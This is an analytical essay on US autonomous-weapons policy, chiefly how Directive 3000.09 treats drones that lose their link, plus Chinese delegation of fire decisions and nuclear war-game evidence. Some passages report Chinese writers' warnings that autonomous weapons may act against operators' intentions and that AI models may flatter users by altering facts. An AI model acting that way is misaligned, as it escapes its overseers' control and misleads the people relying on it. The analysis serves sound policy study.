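In a hypothetical case, an American operator selects a missile launcher on a screen and sends an armed drone to destroy it. Jamming cuts the link during the approach. The drone's camera picks up a radar truck that the operator has never seen, 300 metres from the launcher.

Both versions let the drone attack the launcher without a senior review, because homing in on a target that an operator has selected is a semi-autonomous function. If the launcher leaves the permitted area before the drone arrives, the 2023 version requires the drone to break off.

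An ordinary semi-autonomous drone may not attack the radar truck under either version. The 2012 version barred the attack directly, in its sentence on lost communications. Since 2023 the attack has been barred because the drone is not approved to work autonomously. If the senior officials have approved a mode that searches for new targets after a lost link, the drone may attack the truck. They could have approved such a weapon under the 2012 version too.

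The technical difference between a permitted drone and a forbidden one may be very small. Just Security reports that Anduril, an American arms company, makes Altius drones that can carry out a whole mission by themselves. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. A unit that kept losing drones to jamming would have a strong reason to want that step removed. Both versions of the directive forbid regional commanders to use or modify a weapon in this way without specific approval.

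The operator could also have selected the launcher and the radar truck together, as parts of one missile battery. If the battery counts as a specific target group, the drone may attack either vehicle after losing its link. The rule is harder to apply when the group breaks up. Just Security gives the example of a swarm sent against a tank formation that scouts had spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one.

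A tank moving at an assumed 30 kilometres per hour can travel 10 kilometres in those 20 minutes. The formation could then be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres, which could also contain tanks from outside the formation. An operator who approves a search of that circle has chosen a type of target and an area, which does not count as choosing a group under the 2023 definition.

### What counts as local defence

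The local-defence exemption would not cover the drone in this example. It exempts certain weapons that select their own targets from senior review if an operator supervises them and they are protecting a base or vehicle with people in it from an attack that is very fast or involves many weapons at once. The 2012 version barred these weapons from selecting people as targets, and the 2023 version limits them to equipment.

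The 2012 exemption covered weapons defending a fixed site or the crewed vehicle that carried them. The 2023 version adds networked weapons located elsewhere. It also exempts supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, without repeating the condition that the attack be fast or massive. A commander might therefore argue that an armed escort drone could destroy the radar truck to protect another drone. The escort would still need an operator able to stop it.

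The Patriot crews of 2003 sat beside their equipment, but in a networked defence the operator may supervise a launcher from another site. Jamming can then remove the supervision that justified the launcher's exemption. The directive defines a supervised weapon by its design, so the launcher would probably remain exempt even though nobody could stop it. But under the same definition, operators should be able to end an attack even when the weapon fails, and jamming counts as a cause of failure. Neither version of the directive specifies whether such a launcher should cease fire when it loses its link to the supervisor.

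The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, so it would not govern the automatic network defences that Feaver and Geers thought inevitable. It also excludes manually guided munitions, such as those steered by wire, and mines.

### The waiver for urgent need

In an urgent military need, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review at the request of one of the senior officials involved in it. A drone with a lost-link search mode could then enter service and attack the radar truck without the usual approvals. Neither the operator during the mission nor a general in the field can grant this waiver. The deputy secretary decides in Washington, before the link fails, what the drone may do afterwards, much as Eisenhower gave his commanders instructions in advance.

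A waiver removes the need for senior review but not the general policy that weapons must stay within the commander's intended time and area. Under the 2012 version, a waiver could not drop the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits that exception, although another paragraph still requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews.

Neither version sets an expiry date for a waiver or requires the Pentagon to publish it. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a legislative provision recorded in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, would require the defence secretary to give notice of waivers. Notice would help Congress see how often waivers were replacing the review, but would not stop a waiver from taking effect.

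### The order for a new directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the military and intelligence agencies to broadly speed up their use of AI. It gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required annual reviews after that.

As of early December 2026, there was no public text of an updated directive and no public report that the Pentagon had issued one. The 2023 version is therefore the latest public statement of the rules, and it is unknown what a new one will require of a weapon that loses its link. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex on sensitive national security issues within the same 90 days, so the government may have unpublished guidance.

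The drafters could use the memorandum to justify either restoring the 2012 rule on lost links or leaving it out. The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can monitor or correct a drone that has lost its link, so a strict reading would favour restoring the 2012 rule. But the memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no adversary can disable or degrade the AI systems on which American forces depend. An adversary can easily disable a drone that stops its mission when jammed, so the Pentagon could cite that passage to support letting drones continue on their own.

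Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, was worried about the speed of the revision. In a letter of 12 June, he put six questions to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and asked for answers within two weeks (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). The questions covered friendly fire, harm to civilians, and whether the Pentagon had told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory.

Gallego also asked whether adversaries might deliberately cause accidents with American weapons. An ally that lost civilians to an American drone might close its bases or airspace to American forces, which would greatly help an enemy. The letter does not mention lost links, but a drone that chooses its own targets when jammed would be especially easy to manipulate this way, because an enemy could wait until the drone was near an allied convoy and then jam it.

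Outsiders have little evidence of how the existing rules work in practice. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the process. Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but also no direct official statement that it had not. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the senior review has stopped dangerous designs or whether developers have mostly avoided it by calling their weapons semi-autonomous.

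### The Senate's draft law

Congress could put some of these rules into law, so that the Pentagon could not remove them by revising a directive. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June, five days after Trump signed the memorandum. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the existing review process into law. It would also require weapons to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control.

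It is unclear whether a drone without a link can meet these requirements. A legislator could reasonably read them as banning a drone from choosing new targets after its link is jammed, while a Pentagon lawyer might argue that a drone satisfies them if it allows supervision under normal conditions. The association's summary lists no separate rule for lost communications. Including the 2012 sentence would settle the question.

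The draft would also set up a database of failures and near misses. The database could be the most useful part of the draft for judging a lost-link rule, because it might show how often jammed weapons pursue the wrong target without hitting it. The draft is stricter about nuclear weapons, and would prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate one.

The bill's prospects were uncertain in late 2026. The law firm briefing *Defense Readout* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026) reports that the House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate committee's bill stalled on 14 July when a vote to begin debate failed. By mid-November, staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise. Both versions expire if Congress does not pass a final bill before 3 January 2027.

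The rules on autonomy may well return even then. They largely follow a bill that Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced in June, and Republicans on the committee accepted them into the draft. Reed is now in line to chair the committee when Democrats take control of the Senate.

### A new command and a small review staff

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that would build and supply drones and robots for all the armed services, with a four-star officer in charge. Hegseth said that war was changing faster than "the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

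The Autonomous Warfare Command did not yet exist in early December. A Pentagon memo of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating its commander and 1 October 2027 for reaching initial operating capability. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the command's approved mission, which is about building and sustaining large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems. The mission contains no rule on when those systems may fire.

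The plans could still affect the lost-link problem by increasing the number of weapons that need review. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) reports that the Army wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous fires, meaning weapons such as artillery and missiles, by fiscal year 2028. Under the 2023 directive, the same few senior officials must review any new autonomous weapon that isn't exempt, and must review it again when engineers substantially change its software or its targets. In Ukraine, developers have had to keep retraining recognition software as the enemy adapts. Following the directive faithfully could therefore create a long queue of reviews, which would increase the pressure for waivers.

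An October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, suggests that the Pentagon is poorly staffed for this kind of oversight. The office surveyed officials responsible for ten military AI projects, including tools that identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The division that helps teach the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

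This evidence about Directive 3000.09 is indirect because the understaffed division does not conduct the senior review. The survey was also small, and some projects were at an early stage. But the directive's 2023 version depends on monitoring to catch changes that could make a fielded weapon attack the wrong target. It also relies on the Pentagon's office for operational testing, whose budget the administration has proposed cutting by two-thirds. Replacing a fixed rule with case-by-case judgment makes sense only if enough people are available to review each case.

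### Should the sentence come back?

A firm rule is easy to test. Engineers can cut the link while an unselected vehicle is in view and see what the drone does. If it does not attack the vehicle in 300 independent trials, they can be 95 percent confident that it would attack in fewer than 1 percent of cases under the same conditions, though real jamming and terrain may differ. The directive's general standard, that a design allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", is much harder to test. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that this phrase was deliberately vague because the right amount of judgment depends on the circumstances.

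The rule also reduces the danger that jamming meant only as a warning in a crisis will trigger an attack, because a jammed drone may attack only targets that an operator has already selected.

Opponents of a firm rule can reply that it rewards jamming. An army could surround its vehicles with cheap jammers and so protect any that American operators had not yet spotted. The rule would most hinder attacks on mobile launchers, which may come out of hiding only after the link has failed. Some advocates of autonomy add that adversaries will accept fewer limits on their own weapons.

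Operators can avoid part of this loss by selecting groups of targets in advance. Suppose they send two drones against each of five launchers, and each drone has a 75 percent chance of destroying its target. On average, the first drones to arrive will destroy 3.75 launchers, leaving the same number of drones with nothing to attack. If the operators select all five launchers as one group before takeoff, a spare drone can move on to a surviving launcher even after losing its link. The 2012 rule allowed this and barred only attacks on targets outside the group, which are the attacks most likely to surprise the operators.

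A more serious objection is that circumstances differ too much for one rule. A drone that searches for warships in an empty stretch of ocean during a declared war is less likely to hit civilians than one that searches for trucks near a town. Senior reviewers can approve the naval weapon and reject the other, while a fixed rule treats both alike and might deny the Navy a useful weapon without protecting anybody. This is a good argument for exceptions, but the 2012 version already allowed them with senior approval.

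Britain's 2026 debate is about whether to let machines choose targets, and Semafor has reported that British officials are interested in relaxing human control. Since 2012, American policy has permitted weapons that choose their own targets, subject to approval. If Britain also decides to permit them, it will still have to settle what a weapon with a human operator may do when it loses contact with that operator. A minister could, for example, accept autonomous interceptors against missiles but forbid an ordinary attack drone from becoming autonomous when jammed.

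That distinction is the best reason to restore the sentence. The 2023 version can produce the same result, but only if developers recognise a lost-link search as an autonomous mode and submit it for review. The 2012 sentence explicitly barred them from letting a lost link widen a semi-autonomous weapon's authority. Keeping it would have had little downside, since the senior officials could still approve a different design.

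However, a lost-link rule would not cover a weapon that never had a link, like the Russian drones sent toward the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Under either American version, such a drone would count as autonomous from launch, and whether it could fly would depend only on the senior review or a waiver of it.

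## Whether China would hand fire decisions to machines if its command posts were struck

The argument that China would let machines fire in a war over Taiwan has four steps. First, China and the United States each plan to strike the other's command nodes early. Second, China's People's Liberation Army depends on central control, so those strikes would paralyse it. Third, weapons that select their own targets need no link to headquarters and do not disobey. Fourth, China's leaders would therefore let those weapons fire.

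Several Americans have argued for parts of this claim. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body created by Congress, warned in 2021 that China may "not be constrained by the same rigorous testing and ethical code" as the US military. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) quote the warning at the start of *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a survey of Chinese military articles. Larry Wortzel, a former American military attaché in Beijing, told The Washington Times (2025) that Chinese military writings show an aggressive push toward autonomous systems and AI-enabled "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to hitting it.

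Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul studied thousands of Chinese procurement requests and concluded in 2026 that China's leaders do not fully trust their chain of command and may use AI to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps (Lim 2026, *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*). They had in mind software that advises commanders rather than software that fires weapons.

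Even if the prediction about China is correct, it would not justify American autonomous weapons. Phillips and colleagues want such weapons because China could cut American communications links, and that argument does not depend on what China does with its own drones. If Chinese drones did start choosing targets after losing contact, the United States might do better to buy interceptors and jam-resistant radios than to build similar drones.

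### Plans to attack command

Chinese strategists describe modern war as "systems confrontation", which a military wins through "systems destruction warfare". *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (Stokes, 2024) explains that American ships, aircraft and satellites are powerful because they share data, but that this also makes them depend on one another. China can therefore attack the weak points that connect them, such as satellite links and supply systems, instead of fighting ship against ship.

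In *Command Confrontation*, Kania (2025) finds that leading Chinese theorists expect command and intelligence networks to be the primary targets. These theorists want to paralyse the enemy's networks while keeping China's running. China seems to have begun preparing in peacetime. Kania cites Volt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that came to light in 2023, as an example of gaining access to critical infrastructure for use in a possible war.

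American intentions are harder to judge. The attack on Iran in February 2026 began with strikes on command and control, but Iran had no nuclear weapons, and a president might hesitate to bomb headquarters on the Chinese mainland. Jamming and hacking would be easier to approve and could temporarily cut the same links. Chinese planners have to prepare for the bombing of their headquarters anyway, so the first step of the argument is fairly sound.

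### Buried cables and empty posts

The second step, that the strikes would cause paralysis, is weaker. Kania describes a military network based on underground fibre-optic cables, supplemented by satellites and short-wave radio. She considers it more resilient and redundant than the American and NATO systems that China learned from. Since 2016 the Central Military Commission, the party body that runs the armed forces, has had a joint operations command centre, and so has each regional theatre command. An attacker who disabled the centre in Beijing would still have to find and disable the theatre headquarters.

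According to Kania, China also encourages front-line commanders to use their "subjective initiative", while keeping tight control over strategy and joint operations. The four-step argument leaves out these officers. A brigade commander who can act on general instructions is an alternative to both paralysis and letting machines decide when to fire, and Iran relied on such officers in 2026.

It is doubtful whether China has enough capable officers. Since 2015 its leaders have complained about the "five incapables", meaning that some officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. Kania thinks a decade of more realistic training has brought real progress. But Xi Jinping has also purged the top of the armed forces. In August 2026 Lim counted two remaining members on a commission designed for seven: Xi and a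 career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the key leadership posts had a permanent holder.

Iran had named successors before the war. China has many acting commanders in peacetime, and an attack could kill them before their successors were chosen. This could paralyze China's command, though probably more from a shortage of trusted officers than from broken communication lines.

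### Weapons that need headquarters too

Some military AI would fail along with the headquarters. Chinese writers cited in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey point out that AI and autonomous systems rely on electricity, information networks and command centres, and that an attack on any of these can degrade the systems. A "command brain", the Chinese experts' term for software that helps a staff draw up plans, is certainly vulnerable in this way. A bomb that destroys the staff's building may also destroy its computers or cut them off from the units the staff directs.

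A drone with its own camera and target-recognition software, such as Russia's V2U, can operate without headquarters. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, reports that writers in the PLA Daily, the army's official newspaper, expect swarms to organise themselves through the interaction of many simple drones. If the drones interact by radio, a swarm is less independent than a drone that works alone, because an enemy can jam the signals.

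Machines also follow orders less reliably than the argument requires. A Chinese writer in the 2021 survey describes a drone attack on a Russian air base in Syria in which Russian troops used electronic warfare to take control of 6 of the 13 drones. Building a weapon without a receiver would prevent this kind of hijacking, but would also prevent its owner from recalling it.

Even without enemy interference, a machine may not do what its owners wanted, because it follows its programming and training. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks 2023) reports that in 2017 chatbots meant to spread the Chinese Communist Party's message called the party "corrupt and incompetent". AI systems are far more capable now, but a weapon trained in peacetime still has to cope with an enemy trying to deceive it. Takagi found that PLA Daily writers worried about this because battlefield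 data mixes true and false information that is difficult to check.

### What Chinese writers would let machines decide

China calls the use of AI throughout its armed forces "intelligentization", which RAND (2026) describes as a top priority for Xi Jinping. The term covers maintenance, logistics and planning as well as weapons, so enthusiasm for intelligentization is not evidence of a plan to let machines decide when to fire.

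Pollpeter and Kerrigan read 52 articles published between October 2017 and December 2020, most of them in the PLA Daily. Most of the writers wanted people to stay in command, especially at the strategic level, where leaders decide when to start and stop fighting. They disagreed about lower levels. One wanted commanders at every level to give combat orders personally, and thought total autonomy for machines would be "a disaster for the whole human race". Two others wanted people to assign targets and missions, then let the weapons scout, strike and assess the damage by themselves. A minority expected machines to eventually replace people completely.

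That minority argued mainly from speed and complexity. A 2020 Stanley Center paper on Chinese military AI similarly predicts that hypersonic weapons and swarms will bring "flash wars", in which fighting between autonomous systems "might be the only way out". If the argument from speed persuades China's leaders, they may let machines fire in some kinds of combat even when their command posts are intact, and an American decision to spare those posts would not prevent it.

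Official writing has since put more emphasis on human control. Lim searched PLA Daily articles from 2018 to mid-2026 for statements that a human commander keeps the final decision or bears responsibility for it. The number rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while articles mentioning AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513, so the share grew from about 4.7 to 6.1 percent. Lim points out that keyword counts from an official newspaper show what the institution is willing to endorse, not what its officers privately believe. They are an even weaker guide to secret wartime orders. In 1964, for example, President Johnson falsely denied in public that the authority to use nuclear weapons had been pre-delegated.

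China's rules do little to prevent orders that hand fire decisions to machines. Kania (2020), in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, knew of no Chinese counterpart to the American directive on autonomous weapons. In 2018 Chinese diplomats at the United Nations said they wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but they defined these narrowly. To count, a weapon had to be lethal, work with no human involvement at any point in the task, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately and keep learning in ways that exceeded human expectations.

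The Russian drones sent toward the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia would probably fall outside this definition. Nobody could stop them after launch, but they were programmed to look for particular types of object, and there is no sign that they learned in flight. A Chinese drone that searched for ships after losing its link would fall outside the ban for the same reasons.

Equipment is less of an obstacle to automated firing than it was. In 2020 Kania found no direct evidence that China had fielded an "AI weapon" as China uses the term, and in 2024 Stokes still saw no meaningful AI-enabled autonomy in China's lethal weapons. By 2026 Bresnick and his co-authors had found prototypes for targeting, undersea tracking and other tasks. Russia already builds drones that choose targets, and China is the world's largest exporter of military drones, so China can almost certainly build them too.

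Designers can also put several levels of control into one weapon. Kania quotes a senior Chinese missile designer who expected commanders to be able to steer future cruise missiles in real time, give them new tasks in flight, or fire and forget them. By contrast, the designer of the GJ-1, an armed Chinese drone, said that it could land by itself in unexpected conditions. That is a cautious rule, though a software update might change it.

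The forecast is therefore most plausible for conventional drones and missiles with a limited search area, such as a stretch of sea that Chinese forces have declared closed, and least plausible for nuclear weapons. Cunningham (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China*, finds that China gives top leaders' strict control over alerting and using nuclear weapons priority even over the command system's survival. Xi's 2024 statement with Biden on human control of nuclear use is consistent with that priority.

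### Distrust of officers and distrust of machines

Stokes thinks Mao's rule that "the party controls the gun" could lead China's leaders to trust programmable machines more than people, or to avoid AI because they cannot be sure what controls its actions. He considers it unclear which view will prevail.

A leader who has removed most of his senior generals may well find drones attractive, because they cannot defect, refuse an order on conscience or join a coup. But he may also be reluctant to let software make a decision that he would not trust to a general, especially if nobody can explain how the software reached it. Chinese units also have political commissars, party officials with authority equal to the commander's. A commissar can object to a commander's order, but cannot object to a target that a drone chooses after losing its link. Wortzel expects this dual command to slow China down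 as AI systems require quick, decentralised responses.

Beijing would still have to trust people if it used machines, because somebody has to load the target list, set the search area and switch the weapon to autonomous mode. If it distrusts the officers who do this, it has to send its own technicians or lock the settings centrally, and locked settings may be out of date by the time the link to command fails.

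Soviet leaders faced a similar choice with Perimeter. They would not pre-delegate the decision to fire to generals, but they still kept a crew in the bunker. The precedent suggests that leaders who distrust their officers can build extensive automatic systems and still leave the last decision to a human. It is a weaker guide to conventional drones, where a mistake does far less harm.

The purges may also spoil the data that military AI depends on. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to exaggerate their units' readiness, and Lim argues that software trained on their reports will learn the exaggerations. Disciplinary rules issued at the end of 2025 warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". Yet Lim found that none of roughly 57,000 articles on AI, command or party control connected political pressure to misreport with the quality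 of data for AI. Liu (2026) reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that the PLA Daily called for action against a related problem, AI models that alter facts to match their users' biases.

Lim adds that false reports do much less harm to systems trained mainly on sensor data, such as those that recognise targets. If so, the purges damage the advisory software that could compensate for weak commanders more than the target-recognition software. Chinese leaders could then have weapons that work better than their planning tools, and would be more tempted to delegate firing decisions to the weapons.

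### Chinese warnings about losing control

In *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, Bresnick (2024) reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles, most by people with ties to the armed forces or the defence industry. In almost every article that discussed escalation, the writers argued that AI would make it harder to control. Scholars linked to the air force wrote that AI would "aggravate the uncontrollable degree" of crises. Others feared that autonomous weapons could push the two sides toward "infinite escalation", or that governments racing each other would deploy systems before testing them properly.

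Similar worries appear in the official press. Takagi examined about 370 articles on military theory that the PLA Daily published in 2023, of which 132 discussed intelligentization. These articles warned that unmanned weapons could act against their operators' intentions and make unintended first strikes more likely, and that military operations could move faster than political leaders can decide.

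These fears conflict with an older Chinese confidence in managing crises. Bresnick notes that official military guidance from 2013 treated measured escalation as useful for achieving political aims, and that some theorists still consider Beijing good at controlling conventional conflicts. A government with that confidence might hand over some authority during a crisis to show resolve, expecting to take it back later, but the newer articles give reasons to doubt that it could.

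The warnings are not policy, and Bresnick saw no sign that Beijing would soon change its guidance. Other Chinese writers welcome the same speed. One in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey calls the ability to strike first the "eternal winning mechanism" of war. Takagi concludes that the armed forces understand the dangers of AI but are pursuing it anyway because they expect it to create new forms of warfare. The warnings make careless delegation less likely, but they are weak evidence against delegation under pressure, since Eisenhower approved his own instructions despite serious misgivings.

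### From a bombed headquarters to a nuclear alert

Attacks on command could lead to nuclear war even if no machine had authority to fire. Barry Posen, an American political scientist, set out the argument in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), a book about a possible war between NATO and the Soviet Union. Conventional attacks can damage an enemy's nuclear forces, or the radars and headquarters they need, even when the attacker only wants to win the conventional battle. The enemy sees its ability to retaliate shrinking and cannot be sure that the damage is unintended. Caitlin Talmadge applied the argument to China in *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017).

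In a war over Taiwan, American commanders would want to stop the conventional missiles hitting their ships and airbases. China's Rocket Force, which fires those missiles, also controls the country's land-based nuclear missiles, and some of its missiles can carry either kind of warhead. If the Americans bombed the force's command posts and communication sites, then attacked its mobile launchers, staff officers in Beijing could lose contact with several brigades. They might know that launchers had been hit, but not whether the Americans meant to hit the nuclear ones.

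Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 100 launchers in the region, 20 of them nuclear, and American pilots cannot tell them apart. If the pilots destroy half the launchers, they will on average destroy ten nuclear ones without meaning to. To Beijing, losing half the region's nuclear launchers and the links to the rest would look much like the start of a nuclear first strike, in which an attacker tries to destroy the other side's weapons before they can be used.

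Satellites create the same danger for both countries. American early-warning satellites detect the launch of both conventional and nuclear missiles. China might blind them only to help its conventional missiles get through, but the United States would also lose part of its warning of a nuclear attack. Similarly, an American attack on Chinese communication satellites could cut off both conventional and nuclear units.

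Beijing would then have several bad options. It could wait and perhaps lose more missiles. It could disperse its remaining nuclear launchers and raise their alert level, but the Americans would probably notice and might think it was preparing to attack. It could give brigade commanders advance authority to fire, but it insists on strict central control. Talmadge thinks Chinese leaders could plausibly see limited nuclear use as their least bad option, despite China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. In her account, their fears may matter more than the actual damage, and the United States would not have intended the escalation.

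AI could leave leaders less time to sort this out. Stokes warns that better attacks on command, together with faster command systems, could put "use or lose" pressure on leaders in both countries. Watson, in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, imagines a crisis in which software detects unusual fleet movements near a contested strait and classifies them as preparations to deploy missiles. Within minutes, political leaders receive recommended responses with confidence scores, before anyone is certain what is happening.

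### Why Beijing might hold back

China has enlarged its nuclear arsenal since Talmadge wrote in 2017. The more weapons it has in silos, in submarines and on mobile launchers, the less a conventional campaign near Taiwan can threaten its ability to retaliate. Cunningham also found that China has several independent ways to communicate with its mobile missiles, so losing one network would not necessarily cut them off. The larger arsenal and the backup communications make it safer for China's leaders to wait before firing, but only if they know what has survived, and an attack on command could deprive them of that knowledge.

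Chinese leaders also have strong reasons to avoid using nuclear weapons, because doing so would invite American nuclear retaliation. Bresnick reports that Chinese theorists are less optimistic about controlling nuclear escalation than conventional escalation. Theorists with such doubts are unlikely to recommend starting a limited nuclear war.

In a partly similar case, Russia did not use nuclear weapons after Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bomber bases in June 2025. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to interpret the attack as the start of a nuclear first strike. An American campaign against China's Rocket Force would be far more alarming.

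The United States could reduce the danger by not attacking some headquarters and satellites. It would need to know which ones serve nuclear forces and accept that the same sites might help China direct conventional missiles at American ships. China could help by separating its nuclear and conventional networks, but that would show the United States which targets matter most. These objections make the path Talmadge describes less likely, but still possible.

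Delegating fire decisions to conventional drones would make the fighting harder to stop. If Chinese leaders wanted a pause after losing their command posts, drones that had lost contact with them might keep attacking ships for as long as their fuel and instructions allowed. American commanders would see the attacks continue and could conclude that Beijing had rejected a pause.

### Delegating because the other side might

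Chinese and American officials have accused each other's countries of putting too little restraint on military AI. On 11 March 2026 Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, criticised "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death" and insisted that weapons stay under human control. According to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*, he was responding to reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted access to American companies' AI. In 2021 the American commission had given nearly the same warning about China. A Chinese planner could also point out that the American directive dropped its explicit lost-link rule in 2023.

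Neither government can easily check what the other has done. Kania (2020) notes that a weapon's appearance does not show how autonomous it is, and its owner could change the software after an inspection. Sacks argues that secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether an autonomous weapon is meant for attack or defence. Because striking first with such weapons may bring an advantage, each government has reason to fear the other's weapons even if both want only to defend themselves. Wortzel worries that an enemy might misjudge which Chinese forces are under human control.

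Leaders can grant authority to fire only while they can still reach their forces, so a leader who expects an attack on headquarters has to do it beforehand, perhaps because of a rumour about the other side. Watson recalls the American strategist Thomas Schelling's warning that when each side fears waiting, both can have reason to strike first even if neither is aggressive. The same fear can give both sides reason to delegate early.

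An example with invented scores shows how this could happen. Each government scores 4 if both keep people in charge and 1 if both delegate to machines. If only one delegates, it scores 3, because it gains speed but risks accidents, and the other scores 0, because its forces react too slowly.

A government that sees a 30 percent chance that the other will delegate expects 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 points from keeping people in charge and 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4 from delegating, so it keeps people in charge. If its estimate rises to 60 percent, it expects 1.6 points from keeping people in charge and 1.8 from delegating, so it delegates. The two choices score equally at 50 percent. Both governments still prefer the outcome in which nobody delegates, but an intelligence report or a boastful speech may be enough to push one of them past that point, which would justify the other's fear that it would delegate.

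Sacks suggests that openly switching weapons to autonomous mode can signal determination, for example when uncrewed ships enforce a naval blockade. The threat is most stable if the ships attack reliably at a known line and the approaching navy believes they will. But a navy that hears the announcement cannot tell a working system from a bluff, and may respond by switching its own weapons to autonomous mode.

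In the example, each government has to consider the other's choice only because keeping people in charge scores 0 when the other delegates. If better-protected headquarters and spare links raised that score to 1, keeping people in charge would never be the worse choice, whatever the other government did. China's investment in buried cables and regional command centres may therefore make delegation less likely on both sides, because the United States has less reason to hurry if China can wait. Attacks on command have the opposite effect. An American strike that silenced the theatre headquarters would gain time for American ships but also remove the officers best placed to keep people in charge of China's weapons.

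## War games on delegation, automation and escalation

The example of two governments deciding whether to delegate uses invented scores, because nobody has watched two nuclear powers make that choice. Researchers have tried to supply the missing evidence with war games, in which people or, more recently, language models play national leaders in a crisis. Unlike a war, a game can be repeated with one fact changed to see whether the players decide differently.

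### Teams told that an enemy could silence their missiles

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested how leaders react when their nuclear command is vulnerable in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. Over two years, they ran a crisis game with 580 players in 115 teams. More than half the players had at least 15 years of professional experience, though only 16 percent described themselves as nuclear experts. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country and spent about three hours on two scenarios. In the first, a neighbour of equal strength incites an uprising in a border region and declares the region its own. In the second, the neighbour invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first.

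The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. Teams in the first group learned that the enemy had a cyber weapon that would probably stop them from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Teams in the second group had such a weapon to use against the enemy. The third group had both the weakness and the weapon, and the fourth had neither.

No team launched a nuclear attack in the first scenario and only 9 percent did in the second, although many strategists expect a government that fears losing its nuclear weapons to use them early. All the teams that launched one had the cyber weapon. In the second scenario, 21 percent of the teams that had only the cyber weapon used nuclear weapons, as did 11 percent of those that also had the weakness. Among players on teams with only the weakness, 60 percent in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said it had made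 them more restrained about nuclear use. Some doubted that their nuclear weapons would work at all.

However, the groups were small. If the teams were split evenly, each group had about 29, and no nuclear use among 29 teams is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10 percent. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that a vulnerable government would never strike early. It better supports the comparison between groups, in which confidence in an attack was more dangerous than fear of one.

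The weakness led many teams to plan to pass launch authority to lower commanders or to automate the launch. Schneider and colleagues do not say how many teams did so, but they quote several of the written plans. One team wanted to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Another would let lower-level commanders retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the nuclear command network, and would tell the enemy so. A third planned to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could retaliate if the country suffered a nuclear attack or if "we lose the war", though a submarine crew that had lost contact could hardly judge whether the war was lost.

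The game could not show whether delegation would have led to nuclear use, because the teams had no live opponent and no umpire worked out the consequences of their plans. A team that delegated launch authority never learned what its commanders did with it and faced no penalty for delegating. Schneider and colleagues warn that delegation and automation make accidental launches more likely, but they base this on earlier research.

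Some of the plans would have been very dangerous in combination. In the second scenario, 82 percent of the teams with only the cyber weapon used it against the enemy's nuclear command network, as did 92 percent of those with both the weapon and the weakness. Many players considered this less escalatory than other attacks, partly because it might stay secret. But one team had made a successful attack of this kind a condition for its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons. An opponent with the cyber weapon would probably have met that condition while thinking it was choosing a cautious option. North Korea's 2022 law creates the same danger.

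Players also trusted the cyber weapon more than the evidence justified. The researchers described the weapon and the weakness in nearly identical words, with the same uncertainties, but players tended to believe in the weapon and play down the weakness. In the second scenario, just over 30 percent of the teams without a cyber weapon included one in their plans anyway. Of the 43 teams that described a campaign to disable the enemy's nuclear forces, all but four included a cyber attack on nuclear command.

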